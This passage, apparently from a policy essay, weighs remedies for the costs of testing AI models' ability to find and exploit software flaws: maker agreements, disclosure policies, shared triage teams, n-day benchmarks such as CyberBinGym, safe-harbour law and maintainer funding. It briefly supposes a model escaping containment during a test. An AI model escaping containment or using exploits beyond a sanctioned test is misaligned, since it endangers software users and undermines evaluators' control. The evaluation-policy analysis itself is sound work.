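A government institute has no product to sell, but its government wants to know how dangerous the models are, and it may be able to ask a national cybersecurity agency for help with a difficult flaw. An academic usually needs a publishable result, and the many papers on n-days show that old flaws are enough for that. Academics therefore have the most reason to choose safer targets. This is a prediction from their incentives, and testing it would require the records of rejected targets described earlier.

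### What the remedies would fix

**Agreements with software makers.** An evaluator can ask the software maker for permission before the test and agree on who receives the exploit, how many reports the maker can take and when the evaluator may publish. Google already gives standing permission for one target through its v8CTF programme, which Lee and Brumley cite. The programme pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of each bug in each deployed version of V8, and it accepts n-days as well as new flaws. The target is realistic because the exploit has to retrieve a secret string from Google's own servers.

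Evaluators lose some independence when they need a software maker's permission to test its products. The maker can exclude its weakest product, insist that findings stay secret or refuse to work with a critic. Google, Microsoft and Apple make both widely used software and AI models, so if evaluators always needed permission, these companies could influence how evaluators test their rivals' models. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing the terms of each agreement and any refusal.

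Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting flaws. Disclosure policies can promise researchers some protection from legal action. Evaluators may need these policies when a model finds a flaw in AI software, as happened with ComfyUI.

**A shared team to check reports.** A small laboratory could hand its crashes to specialists who confirm them, remove duplicates and contact the makers. This would lower the cost d of handling each flaw, which probably matters most to academics, without making the test less realistic. Gold Eagle offers some of this work in the United States. But the laboratory would have to wait in the same queue as large developers, trust another organization with its unpatched flaws, and accept that a government can see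 them. A team run by universities or a non-profit would be more independent, but it would need funding.

Testing on n-days, flaws that are already public, avoids most of the disclosure work, but the evaluator still has to guard the results because the exploits can be dangerous. In *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents received compiled vulnerable and patched versions of a program, with no source code or description of the flaw. On a set of 20 tasks, an agent exploited two without the patched version and five with it. Of 20 tasks that it had solved before, the agent could still exploit two with standard protections switched on.

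N-day tests are also worse at showing whether a model can find a new flaw. The Illinois team's zero-days show that even n-day tests need a plan for unexpected finds. A compromise would be to run most tasks on n-days and add a small search of current software that ends after, say, ten confirmed flaws. The limit would keep the workload predictable, but it would hide the difference between a model that can find ten flaws and one that can find a hundred.

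A safe harbour law could protect evaluators who test with permission, isolate their models, report what they find and keep exploits secure. It would not make tests less realistic, and it would help small institutions most because they have the fewest lawyers. Connecticut's definition is a useful start, but a full safe harbour would also bar developers from treating a permitted test as misuse. Legislators would have to decide whether an evaluator keeps its protection after a model escapes. Automatic protection would reward poor containment. A fairer rule would protect an evaluator that had met a published containment standard, while still letting victims recover their losses.

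Funding more maintainers for open-source software would shorten the wait for a patch, and so the time an evaluator has to guard an exploit. Evaluators could then test widely used projects without adding to a backlog of unread reports. The funding would do little to reduce evaluators' own costs, since someone would still have to confirm and write up each flaw. It could also make maintainers less independent if most of it came from AI companies. Daniel Stenberg was free to reject most of Mythos's findings in curl, and a maintainer whose salary came from the model's developer might find that harder. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that they do not control, so that maintainers do not depend on the developer whose reports they judge.
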